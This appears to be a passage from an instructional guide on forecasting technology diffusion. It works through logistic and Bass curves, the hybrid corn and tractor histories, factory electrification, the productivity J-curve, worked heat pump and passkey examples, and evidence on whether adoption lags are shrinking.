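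The two kinds of lag are easy to confuse in the case of electricity. Half of American homes had electric light about 37 years after Pearl Street opened. The average cross-country lag, counted from the same opening, is 49 years, but it ends when electricity first reaches a country, and most homes there may still have had none. The Belgian forecaster's date of 2060 is also an arrival date. To predict when half of Belgian homes will be connected to the system, the forecaster still has to add the time the system takes to spread between households.

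## Fitting an adoption curve to early figures

Early figures on a technology's use are evidence of how fast it will spread. Forecasters usually project them by fitting an S-shaped curve. A close fit is easy to get, but the long-range forecast depends heavily on the curve's ceiling, and the first few years provide very little evidence of where that is.

### The logistic curve

The most common S-shaped curve is the *logistic*:

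**S = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))**

*S* is the share of possible users who have adopted by year *t*, *C* is the ceiling, *k* is the curve's speed, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Long before year *m*, the term with *e* is very large, so *S* is close to zero. In year *m* the term equals 1 and *S* is half of *C*. After that the term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches *C*.

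At any moment, the share of users, *S*, grows at a rate of *k* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*C*) per year. Growth is slow at first because *S* is small, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. It is fastest when *S* is half the ceiling, *C*.

If the forecaster knows the ceiling, the curve can be rearranged into a straight line:

**ln(S / (C − S)) = k(t − m)**

The forecaster calculates the left side for each year, plots the results and reads *k* from the slope. The same equation gives the diffusion time. At 10% of the ceiling, *S*/(*C* − *S*) is 10/90, or 1/9. At 90% it is 9. The logarithm therefore has to climb from −ln(9) to ln(9), a distance of 2 ln(9), which equals ln(81). It climbs by *k* each year, so:

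**diffusion time = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k**

A technology with a *k* of 1 takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users, and one with a *k* of 0.2 takes about 22 years.

### Hybrid corn

The best-known use of this curve is in *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of why American farmers in some regions adopted hybrid seed much earlier and faster than those in others. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred strains of corn, yielded about 15 to 20% more than the seed it replaced.

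He fitted a curve to the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. This reduced each region's history to three numbers: its ceiling, its speed of adoption and the year in which it reached 10% of that ceiling. The table gives his results for six states, with diffusion times calculated from the speeds.

| State | Year at 10% of ceiling | Speed (*k*) | Diffusion time, years | Ceiling |
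|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

The Iowa curve agrees well with the raw figures, which rose from 6% of acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late mainly because they had no suitable seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good southern ones appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies first entered the markets where they expected to sell the most. The crucial breeding work took place in Connecticut, but commercial production first grew rapidly in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region where farmers grew the most corn.

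Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where switching was more profitable. A 20% gain in yield adds 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 4 on an acre that yields 20. Griliches measured profitability by a region's usual yield and the average number of acres of corn per farm. Together these accounted for about two thirds of the variation between states in the speed of adoption, after an adjustment for their different ceilings, and 71% of the variation in the ceilings.

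Rural sociologists had used education, status and personality to explain who adopted first. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches conceded that poor corn and poor people usually went together in the United States, which makes it hard to separate the effect of profit from that of personal characteristics. His best evidence for profit was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers weren't especially poor. He thought personal characteristics could still explain which farmers went first, because they vary more between neighbours than between regions.

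### Twelve industrial innovations

Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) tracks the spread of twelve innovations among the larger firms in four American industries: coal, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Most of these innovations required heavy equipment, unlike hybrid seed, which farmers could try cheaply on a corner of a field.

*Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) summarises Mansfield's results. The time it took for half the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8, and full adoption often took 20 years or more. Every firm in the sample eventually adopted all the innovations, so Mansfield could set the ceiling at 100% and compare only their speed of adoption.

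He measured profitability by dividing the payback time firms required of an investment by the innovation's actual payback time. If firms wanted their money back within four years and the innovation paid for itself in two, the ratio was 2. Each one-point increase in this ratio raised *k* by 0.53, while a larger investment relative to the firm's assets lowered *k*. For an innovation with a *k* of 0.3, raising the ratio by half a point would cut the diffusion time from 14.6 years to 7.8.

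Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, says that profitability and investment size typically account for about nine tenths of the variation in adoption speed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Mansfield had only twelve speeds to explain and his equation has six adjustable numbers, one for each of the four industries and one for each of the two influences. Leaving out one innovation, the tin can, also changes the estimates noticeably, but not the direction of either effect.

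Both studies examined technologies that had already largely finished spreading. They are good evidence that profit affects how fast a technology spreads, but neither shows that a forecaster could have drawn the same curves after two or three years.

### The Bass model

The logistic doesn't explain how the first users come to adopt. If *S* is exactly zero, its growth is zero too. The marketing scholar Frank Bass separated first users from imitators in Bass (1969), *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. His model is:

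**dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)**

*F* is the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The last bracket is the share who haven't bought yet. In the first bracket, *p* is their tendency to buy regardless of what others have done, and *q* measures how much existing buyers add to it. If *p* is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with *k* equal to *q*. If *q* is zero, sales are highest at the start and fall from then on, so there is no S-curve.

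Suppose *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38. At launch, sales run at 3% of eventual buyers a year. When half of them have bought, the rate is (0.03 + 0.19) × 0.5, or 11% a year. By the time 90% have bought, it is below 4%. Sales peak about six years after launch, and the diffusion time is 9.5 years.

Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. He also used it to make a long-range forecast for colour television. Other researchers have since applied it to many more products, and *Diffusion of New Products* describes the pattern as repeating across many countries and circumstances.

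A forecaster can also choose *p* and *q* before there are any sales. According to *The Bass Model In Action*, the US Department of Energy did this for solar batteries in 1980, with the help of a survey of home builders. The department concluded that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for users to recommend, and postponed a large-scale introduction until the technology had improved. The model was useful even without a reliable sales figure, because it drew attention to whether early customers would be satisfied.

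The model covers only first purchases, so a forecast of total sales also has to include replacements and second sets. *F* is a share of *eventual* buyers, whose number the forecaster still has to estimate.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The S shape has two main explanations. One is that people learn about a new technology from its users. At first few people can demonstrate it, then many can, and finally hardly anyone is left to convince. Economists call models based on this explanation *epidemic* models because the technology spreads like an infection.

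The other explanation is that a technology is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose everyone already knows about a device, and the amounts that households would pay for it follow a bell curve with an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $150. The price starts at $800 and falls by $100 a year. The share of households for which the device is worth buying then rises as follows:

| Price | $800 | $700 | $600 | $500 | $400 | $300 | $200 |
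|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 2% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 98% |

A steadily falling price produces this S-curve without any household learning from another, because the price passes through the middle of the bell curve, where most households are. Griliches noted that such a curve is almost indistinguishable from a logistic over the usual range of data, so a good fit can't show which explanation is right.

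The explanations differ in how they predict adoption will respond to price changes. If the price stops falling at $600, adoption in the second case stops at 25%. In a pure learning model it keeps rising, because existing users continue to persuade others. If the price drops suddenly, the second explanation predicts an immediate jump in adoption, up to the share of people for whom the new price is low enough. The simplest learning model doesn't include price, so the drop has no effect. If the model is changed so that a lower price makes people easier to persuade, the effect starts small and grows as each new user influences others. A forecaster who expects a long price decline to end therefore needs to know which process has been driving adoption.

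The spread of hybrid corn shows signs of both learning and differences between farms. Almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time. Most tried it on a small part of their land, which suggests they were learning. Griliches thought larger profits sped up learning because farmers notice a large gain sooner than a small one. But learning could not have made hybrids profitable on some of the driest land, so differences between farms helped set the ceiling on adoption.

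Adoption may also depend on the price of something other than the technology itself. Tractors went on sale in the United States in 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell most steeply before 1920, but few farmers bought one in those years. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), whose work Stokey describes, attribute the later surge mostly to wages, which rose sharply from the mid-1930s until the end of the Second World War while tractor prices stayed roughly constant. Tractors needed less labour than horses, so higher wages made them a better buy.

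### The unknown ceiling

Suppose a survey finds that 1.0% of households own a new device in year 0, 1.5% in year 1 and 2.2% in year 2. One forecaster thinks it will remain a hobby and assumes a ceiling of 20%. Another thinks nearly everyone will want one and assumes 90%. Each calculates ln(*S*/(*C* − *S*)) for the three years:

| Year | Share | With a ceiling of 20% | With a ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
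| 0 | 1.0% | ln(1.0/19.0) = −2.944 | ln(1.0/89.0) = −4.489 |
| 1 | 1.5% | ln(1.5/18.5) = −2.512 | ln(1.5/88.5) = −4.078 |
| 2 | 2.2% | ln(2.2/17.8) = −2.091 | ln(2.2/87.8) = −3.687 |

The best straight line through the first set of values has a slope of 0.427 a year, and the line through the second has a slope of 0.401. These slopes are the two values of *k*. The diffusion times are almost the same, at 10.3 and 11.0 years.

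Each line passes through the average of its three values in year 1, so extending it to year 10 means adding nine years of growth:

**Ceiling 20%: −2.516 + 9 × 0.427 = 1.33, so S = 20% / (1 + e^(−1.33)) ≈ 16%**

**Ceiling 90%: −4.084 + 9 × 0.401 = −0.48, so S = 90% / (1 + e^(0.48)) ≈ 35%**

Both curves match all three survey figures to within about 0.01 percentage points, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either of them. They stay close together for several more years:

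| Year | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 20% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.4% |
| Ceiling 90% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 34.5% | 74.0% |

The ceiling affects growth only through the term (1 − *S*/*C*). When *S* is 2.2%, this term is 0.89 for the lower ceiling and 0.98 for the higher one, and a slightly different *k* compensates. Any logistic curve grows almost exponentially while it is far below its ceiling. In year 5 the two forecasts are still less than one percentage point apart, a gap that a household survey could easily miss. They separate clearly in about year 7, when the lower curve has passed half its ceiling.

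Small errors in the data add to the problem. The 2.2% figure could have been rounded from anything between 2.15% and 2.25%. With the 90% ceiling, that alone means the forecast for year 10 could be anywhere from 32% to 37%.

*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, says that the first few periods of sales can give a fairly good forecast. Its examples include video recorders and answering machines, which both became common. Products that stalled at 5% of households could have had similar first years, which is a reason for caution about the claim.

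The ceiling can be hard to identify even with many years of data. Griliches estimated it by eye, plotting each region's figures on special graph paper and adjusting the ceiling until the points formed roughly a straight line. In his 1957 results, the ceiling for north-western Kansas was 95%. By 1960 he reported that adoption in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had levelled off at about 30 to 60%. The areas may not match exactly, but the difference is large.

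Evidence about users gives a better estimate of the ceiling than the curve does. For the household device, the forecaster could ask how many homes have room for one, how many would save money at the expected price and how many already have something that does the job. Physical and organisational obstacles can lower the ceiling as well as delay adoption. If two ceilings remain plausible, the forecast should include a curve for each, with its probability. A forecaster who thinks the 20% ceiling is twice as likely as the 90% one would put the chance of adoption near 16% in year 10 at two in three, and the chance of adoption near 35% at one in three.

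### When the curve itself is wrong

The ceiling, treated so far as unknown but fixed, can change during adoption, and so can the speed of adoption. Metcalfe points out that buyers and manufacturers keep improving a technology as it spreads, which attracts people who had no use for the first version. Makers of the older technology may respond by improving it, as builders of sailing ships did when they faced competition from steam. Limited production capacity can also slow adoption. Griliches could mostly ignore this because seed shortages were local and brief, but ample supply is a poor assumption for a product that needs new factories.

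These changes often produce a lopsided curve, on which growth peaks before adoption reaches half the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, a common example, growth peaks at about 37% of the ceiling. Suppose growth starts to slow when 30% of households have a product. A forecaster using a logistic curve would double that and expect a ceiling of 60%, but on a Gompertz curve the ceiling would be about 82%.

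Combining regions also distorts the curve. Across Nebraska, the speed for hybrid corn was 0.62, which gives a diffusion time of 7.1 years. But in each of the six Nebraska districts that Griliches analysed, diffusion took between 4.7 and 5.4 years. The state took longer because its districts started at different times, from 1937 to 1942. A national curve can therefore make adoption look slower than it is within each region.

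The logistic curve fails more seriously when the data measure how much people use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. It reports that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the figures include intensity of use.

Use of a technology can keep growing after the number of users has levelled off, because firms take time to expand their use. In a later study of American railways, Mansfield found that more than 70% of the 30 railways he sampled took over eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives. A count of railways with at least one diesel engine would not have shown most of that change.

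The logistic is still useful for counting users in a fairly stable group, such as the share of households with a refrigerator. It can also work for measures of use that are shares of a fixed total, such as the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids. Individual farmers increased their hybrid planting gradually, but the share could never exceed 100%. For computing power or electricity consumption, which have no such limit, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of use per person.

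### Signs of an unreliable fit

- **Growth has not slowed yet.** If the percentage growth rate is about the same each year, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Try several ceilings and see how far apart the forecasts are.
- **One more year changes the answer.** Remove the latest figure and fit the curve again. If the forecast for ten years ahead moves by half, it was mostly a guess.
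- **The ceiling rises with every update.** The product may be reaching new kinds of users, or growth may not be logistic at all.
- **The errors form a pattern.** On the straight-line plot, the points should scatter around the line. If they lie below it at both ends and above it in the middle, the assumed ceiling or the type of curve is wrong.
- **The only support is a high R².** This statistic measures how much of the variation a curve accounts for. Griliches got values of 0.89 or more for every state but advised taking them with a grain of salt, because he had left out the figures closest to zero and to the ceiling.
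- **Conditions changed during the early years.** A subsidy, a shortage or a steep price cut can produce a few years of growth that the curve then extends for decades.

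## Finding what will slow a technology down

A curve drawn through early figures shows how fast use is growing but not what is holding it back. Extending it gives a date that is too late if the main obstacle is about to disappear, or too early if the most difficult users are still to come. The electrification of American factories is a good case for studying obstacles, because the engineers who carried it out argued in print for decades about what was slowing it down.

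### What held up the electric factory

The shafts in a steam-powered factory turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Devine cites estimates that turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

Small workshops had the most to gain from the first electric motors. Drawing on an 1891 lecture, Devine explains why in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer version of his study. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower needed as little as 1.5 pounds. A workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man who tended its steam engine. Large mills already had efficient engines, so electricity paid mainly where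 it brought in cheap power from a distance. A mill at Taftville, Connecticut, took power from a dam upriver and used one motor in the basement to drive 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

Group drive began to change factory buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block, which belts from one central shaft could hardly have served. But most engineers of the 1890s advised against giving each machine its own motor. The machines in a group rarely needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be sized for their average load. Separate motors had to handle each machine's peak load, so together they often needed five to seven times as much capacity.

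Unit drive therefore usually cost more to install, and an owner had to pay for a better factory layout before seeing the extra output it brought. Those who had paid for one were enthusiastic. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

The motors and the machines also had to suit each other. Alternating-current motors, on sale from 1892, were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but they ran at one speed, and many machine tools needed several. Having only one speed mattered less once manufacturers began buying machines built for a single job. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line for unit drive, and one engineer was calling for a complete redesign of machine tools. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool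 as a trend.

Cheap power also came late. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Ten years later, utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it, having bought large steam turbines and merged their networks. David and Wright also credit state regulation, which freed utilities from most control by town governments and made it easier to raise money for regional networks. Starting between about 1914 and 1917, the price of utilities' power fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

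Old equipment was the most persistent obstacle. The table uses figures from Devine's longer study, with output per hour rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Steam engines driving machines directly, million horsepower | Manufacturing output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 4.6 | 87 |
| 1899 | 5% | 8.0 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 | 128 |
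| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 | 220 |

Between 1899 and 1909, factories added about 4 million horsepower of electric motors and about as much steam engine capacity. An owner with a new steam engine in 1909 had little reason to replace it in 1915. In 1939 factories still had more than a third of the 1909 steam capacity, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts, turned by electric motors, until 1962.

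Output per hour grew by 14% in the first decade of the 20th century and 12% in the second, no faster than in the 1890s, although electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 53%. Output per hour then grew by 72% in the 1920s. Electricity's share was a poor guide to productivity because a motor turning the old shafts counted as much as one built into a lathe.

But nobody collected statistics on unit drive. Devine uses debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities to infer that it became common after the First World War. Its link to the surge in output therefore depends on an estimated date. David and Wright have more direct evidence that electricity mattered. They find that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, and that this relationship grew stronger during the 1920s. Better management may have contributed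 too. In the early 1920s Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore at the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by taking control of his suppliers and shipping.

A new source of power does not always need this much rebuilding. When manufacturers replaced water wheels with steam engines earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept the shafts and the layout. A forecaster in 1890 who used that change as a reference class for electricity would have missed the main obstacle, which was the need to rebuild factories.

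### Computers and the productivity statistics

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the computer with the electric motor three years after Solow's remark about the missing computer age. According to a later paper by David, growth in American output per hour fell from about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972 to 1.3% between 1972 and 1988, and to 0.8% between 1988 and 1996. Growth rose to around 2% a year in the late 1990s.

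The rise was what David's comparison predicted, but there were other explanations. Many economists suspected a temporary boom. Another possibility is that computers had simply become a larger part of the economy. Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year and software by 15%. But hardware earned only about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its share of income gives the yearly contribution to economic growth:

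**17% × 0.009 + 15% × 0.007 ≈ 0.26 percentage points**

If those shares doubled, the contribution would double too, without any firm reorganising its work. David accepts that this may explain why computers added little, but it doesn't explain why total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989. His own explanation, the cost of reorganising around computers, can't account for the start of the slowdown either, which had begun by the mid-1970s, when the personal computer had barely appeared.

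*The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of lecture slides (Syverson 2022), reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021. A slowdown in so many countries probably has a common cause, but several causes would fit. Robert Gordon thinks people expect too much of recent technology. Lawrence Summers blames secular stagnation, a long period of weak demand and investment. Others think the statistics miss the value of free digital services, though Syverson has calculated that the missing value is probably too small to explain the slowdown.

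The comparison with electricity predicted that computers would bring a surge in growth better than it predicted how long the surge would last. David and Wright trace an era of high growth from the 1920s to the 1970s, while the computer surge ended after about ten years. Forecasters who use the history of factory electrification to predict that a technology's benefits will eventually arrive still have no good estimate of how long those benefits will last.

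### The productivity J-curve

Another explanation of the slowdown is that firms are investing in ways that statisticians don't count. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) make this argument in the paper behind Syverson's slides. A firm that adopts a major technology has to redesign its procedures, train people and fix software. This work has lasting value, but the national accounts don't record most of it as investment. Productivity therefore looks too low while the work is going on, because statisticians count the hours but not what they produced. Later the new procedures raise output, and because they were never counted as capital, the whole gain looks like a rise in productivity.

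A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of product a year. In each of years 1 and 2, ten of them stop making products and instead create new procedures worth 10 units. From year 3 everyone makes products again, and the procedures add 3 units a year to output, a 15% return on the 20 units of product the firm gave up.

| Year | Products made | Procedures created | Measured productivity | Full productivity |
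|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |

Measured productivity divides products by labour. Full productivity also counts the procedures, first as output and then as an input. In year 3, full productivity is 103 units of output divided by 103 units of input (100 of labour and 3 of service from the procedures), so it hasn't changed. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 14%, which looks roughly like a letter J on a graph. The example leaves out any real improvement from the technology to isolate the measurement error.

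The J-curve concerns delays in measuring gains, whereas in factories most of the delay was in the gains themselves. A mill that used a motor to turn its old shafts had not yet increased its output much, so there was little gain for statistics to omit. The distinction matters for forecasting when a technology will benefit firms, because they may benefit some years before the gain appears in official figures.

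Brynjolfsson and his colleagues use share prices to estimate the uncounted investment. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, the other $2 million may reflect the training and procedures that go with them. But that $2 million could also reflect a stock market bubble or expected monopoly profits, and the method works only if share prices are about right.

They find a substantial J-curve for software, a smaller one for computer hardware and, at the time, only small effects for artificial intelligence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the corrected level of American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The extra growth between those dates is:

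**(1.159 / 1.113)^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 0.3% a year**

The correction also raises growth before 2004, so it makes the slowdown smaller only if it added less than 0.3% a year in that earlier period.

### Were farmers slow to buy tractors?

Economists often take slow adoption as a sign of *friction*, which is anything that keeps people from using a technology that would already be profitable, such as a lack of credit or information. Slow adoption is common. Most of the 265 innovations Arnulf Grübler studied had a diffusion time of 15 to 30 years.

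The tractor was a standard example of friction. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, when tractors were already on sale, and still had about 3 million in 1960. Adjusted for inflation, a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one. She attributed part of the delay to limited access to credit.

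Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, a farmer chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. The farmer can rent any of these freely, knows everything about tractors and never has trouble getting credit. Using actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model reproduced the S-curve of tractor adoption and, less closely, the decline of the horse.

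Rising wages were the main reason farmers switched from horses to tractors, because horses needed more labour. Suppose a job takes $20 of horse costs and 100 hours of work, or $35 of tractor costs and 40 hours. At 20 cents an hour, the job costs $40 with horses and $43 with a tractor. At 40 cents, it costs $60 with horses and $51 with a tractor, although neither technology has changed. Manuelli and Seshadri report that real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractor adoption sped up after 1940.

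Tractors also improved, and people who expect a product to improve have a reason to wait. In the model, the cost of owning a tractor for a year, apart from fuel and repairs, is:

**price today − resale price next year / (1 + interest rate)**

If a $1,000 tractor loses 10% of its value to wear in a year and interest is 5%, owning it for that year costs $1,000 − $900/1.05, or $143. If better models will also make equivalent new tractors 10% cheaper next year, the resale price drops to $810 and the cost rises to $229. In this example, fast improvement raises the cost of buying early by 60%, even though it makes the technology more attractive in the long run.

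The model explains the curve without friction, but this doesn't prove there was none. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's numbers to fit the period they were explaining. They also took the quality and price of tractors as given, so the model leaves out any friction that made manufacturers slow to improve them. It also makes the strong assumption that rental markets were perfect, although some farmers did hire out their tractors to neighbours.

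Much of the factory history fits the same account. Before 1914, power from utilities was expensive, the cheapest motors could not change speed, and labour was cheap. An owner who kept his steam engine in 1900 may have been right to do so. David and Wright themselves say adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing usable plant didn't pay.

This changes which part of a past lag a forecaster should use. The decades between the first tractors and their rapid spread include many years in which horses were the better choice on many farms. A new farm machine that is already better than the alternative at today's wages won't necessarily take that long to spread. If it isn't better yet, the forecaster has to estimate when it will be, which means predicting wages and the price of the older technology as well as improvements in the machine.

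### Questions for a new technology

The place to start is whether the present product would pay for a typical user, at current prices and wages. If it wouldn't, early sales say little about how quickly people will adopt a better version. If it would, these questions help to find what else could delay it:

- What do users have to rebuild? Look for users who got the full benefit and list everything they changed, including buildings, software and the order in which people work. A demonstration usually leaves this out.
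- Who needs training? Count the installers, repairers and managers as well as the users. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers with free engineering help, because putting in a motor did not by itself raise output.
- Whose permission do users need? This could be a regulator, a landlord, an insurer or an employer. Ask how long similar approvals took.
- How long does the existing equipment last? Use the age at which owners actually replace it. Working steam engines survived for decades after better options existed.
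- Who loses, and can they delay it? Losers matter most when they control a permit, a standard or a necessary part. They may also cut their prices or improve the old product.

The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt an innovation. Three of them mostly overlap with these questions: the innovation's advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with what people already do, and its complexity. Griliches's work on the profitability of hybrid corn is about relative advantage. The other two are worth checking separately: *trialability*, how easily someone can test the innovation on a small scale, and *observability*, how easily others can see the results. A farmer could plant one field with hybrid seed, and the neighbours could see the crop. A manufacturer could put a motor on one lathe, but that would not show what a new factory layout could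 do.

The delay caused by some obstacles can be estimated in years. If equipment lasts 20 years and its age is evenly spread, owners replace 5% of it a year, so even if every replacement uses the new technology, it takes ten years to make up half of the equipment in use. When several limits apply at once, the tightest one determines how fast adoption can go. When one step has to wait for another, as when builders can't start until a regulator approves a design, the delays add up.

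A forecaster can easily count obstacles twice, because the average lag of a reference class already includes the rebuilding, training and opposition that its members faced. The forecaster should ask the same questions about those cases and adjust the average only for the differences. Otherwise any technology will look slow, because every technology faces a long list of obstacles.

### A heat pump and a passkey

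A heat pump warms a home by drawing heat from the air or ground outside. In a country where nearly every home has a gas boiler, a forecaster should first check how many homes would save money by switching to a heat pump, which depends on the prices of gas and electricity. Some of those homes also need larger radiators or better insulation. Installers need new skills, and tenants need their landlord's agreement. As homes switch, gas suppliers lose customers, and gas may become more expensive for the remaining homes because fewer of them share the fixed cost of the pipes.

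Assume that boilers last 20 years, that 20% of the households replacing one choose a heat pump in the first year, and that this share rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 100%. By the end of year 9, heat pumps are in:

**5% × (0.2 + 0.3 + … + 1.0) = 5% × 5.4 = 27% of homes**

Heat pumps then gain 5% of homes a year and reach half of homes in year 14. They don't reach 90% until year 23, because households that bought a new boiler in the early years are waiting for it to wear out. This assumes there are enough installers. If they can fit heat pumps in only 2% of homes a year, reaching half takes at least 25 years, and training more installers would help more than persuading households.

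A passkey lets someone log in to a website without a password. The user's phone or computer stores a secret code and unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Most recent phones can already do this, so waiting for people to replace old devices is a minor obstacle. Users need little training and, outside work, usually don't need anyone's permission. Website owners have to do most of the rebuilding, because they must change their login systems and find a safe way to let people back in when they lose a phone.

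Passkeys have high trialability, because a user can create one for a single site and keep the old password. Their observability is low, because the main benefit is an attack that never happens. Adoption also requires both that a site offer passkeys and that the user accept one. If half of all sites offer passkeys and half of their users accept, only a quarter of accounts have one, assuming the sites are of similar size.

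The ease of trying a passkey also helps keep passwords in use. A site has a reason to keep both systems as long as some customers have old devices or prefer passwords. Passkeys could therefore spread to most users within a few years while passwords remain in use for decades, so a forecaster needs to say whether a forecast is for the spread of passkeys or the end of passwords.

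## Judging whether adoption is getting faster

Most recorded adoption lags are for technologies that are decades or centuries old. If people now adopt technologies faster, forecasts based on those lags will give adoption dates that are too late. Lags have become shorter on average, but the change differs so much between kinds of technology that a single correction would be wrong for most of them.

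### The evidence that lags are shrinking

The best-known version of the claim that adoption is getting faster comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Kurzweil (2006), the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population, while the web took seven years. *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) reprints a chart that The Economist drew from the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil expects the pace to keep rising until human and machine intelligence merge in about 2045.

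The seven-year figure for the web leaves out the time it took to build the internet, which Fink and colleagues date from 1983. *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a reading of household data by the blogger The Pietist Schoolman, reports that 10% of American homes had internet access in 1994 and 50% in 2001. Access therefore reached a quarter of homes between 11 and 18 years after 1983, still far less than half a century.

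Fink and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because they apply one method to 31 technologies. They fit a line to the logarithm of the adoption lag against the year of invention. Across all countries, the lag falls by 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 62 years. In advanced economies it falls by 0.7% a year and halves about every 102 years. Comin and Mestieri had already found that lags fell over two centuries, most of all in poor countries. But Fink and colleagues extend the same dataset, so the two results are not independent.

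Generative AI is the extreme case. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. In *Foreword*, WIPO's director general, Tang (2026), writes that adoption times have generally fallen from decades to years, and sometimes to days.

WIPO places generative AI at the end of a chart of average adoption lags, but generative AI is not one of the 31 technologies in the study behind the chart. Its lag ends when a country has its first users, while the other lags end at an arrival year estimated from each technology's later growth. For electricity in the United States, the arrival year estimated this way was twenty years after the first customers. Measuring lags to the first users would make many older technologies look faster too.

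### Three predictions for an invention of 2022

The equations from Fink and colleagues have the form:

**ln(lag) = constant − yearly fall × (year of invention − 1820)**

For an invention of 2022, the last bracket is 202. Raising *e* to the power of the result gives the lag in years.

| Equation | ln(lag) | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, all inventions | 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108 | 8.2 |
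| Advanced economies, all inventions | 3.673 − 0.00678 × 202 = 2.303 | 10.0 |
| All countries, inventions after 1990 | 11.96 − 0.0570 × 202 = 0.446 | 1.6 |

One dataset therefore gives predictions that differ by a factor of six, depending on which countries and inventions the forecaster includes.

The first two rows are also odd because the predicted lag is longer for advanced economies than for all countries, even though advanced economies have usually adopted technologies first. For an invention of 1820, the equations give a lag of 77 years for all countries and 39 for advanced economies. The line for all countries falls faster, so the two cross in about 1977, and the predictions extend both lines past that point. Poor countries were catching up, but that is no reason to expect them to overtake rich ones and keep pulling ahead.

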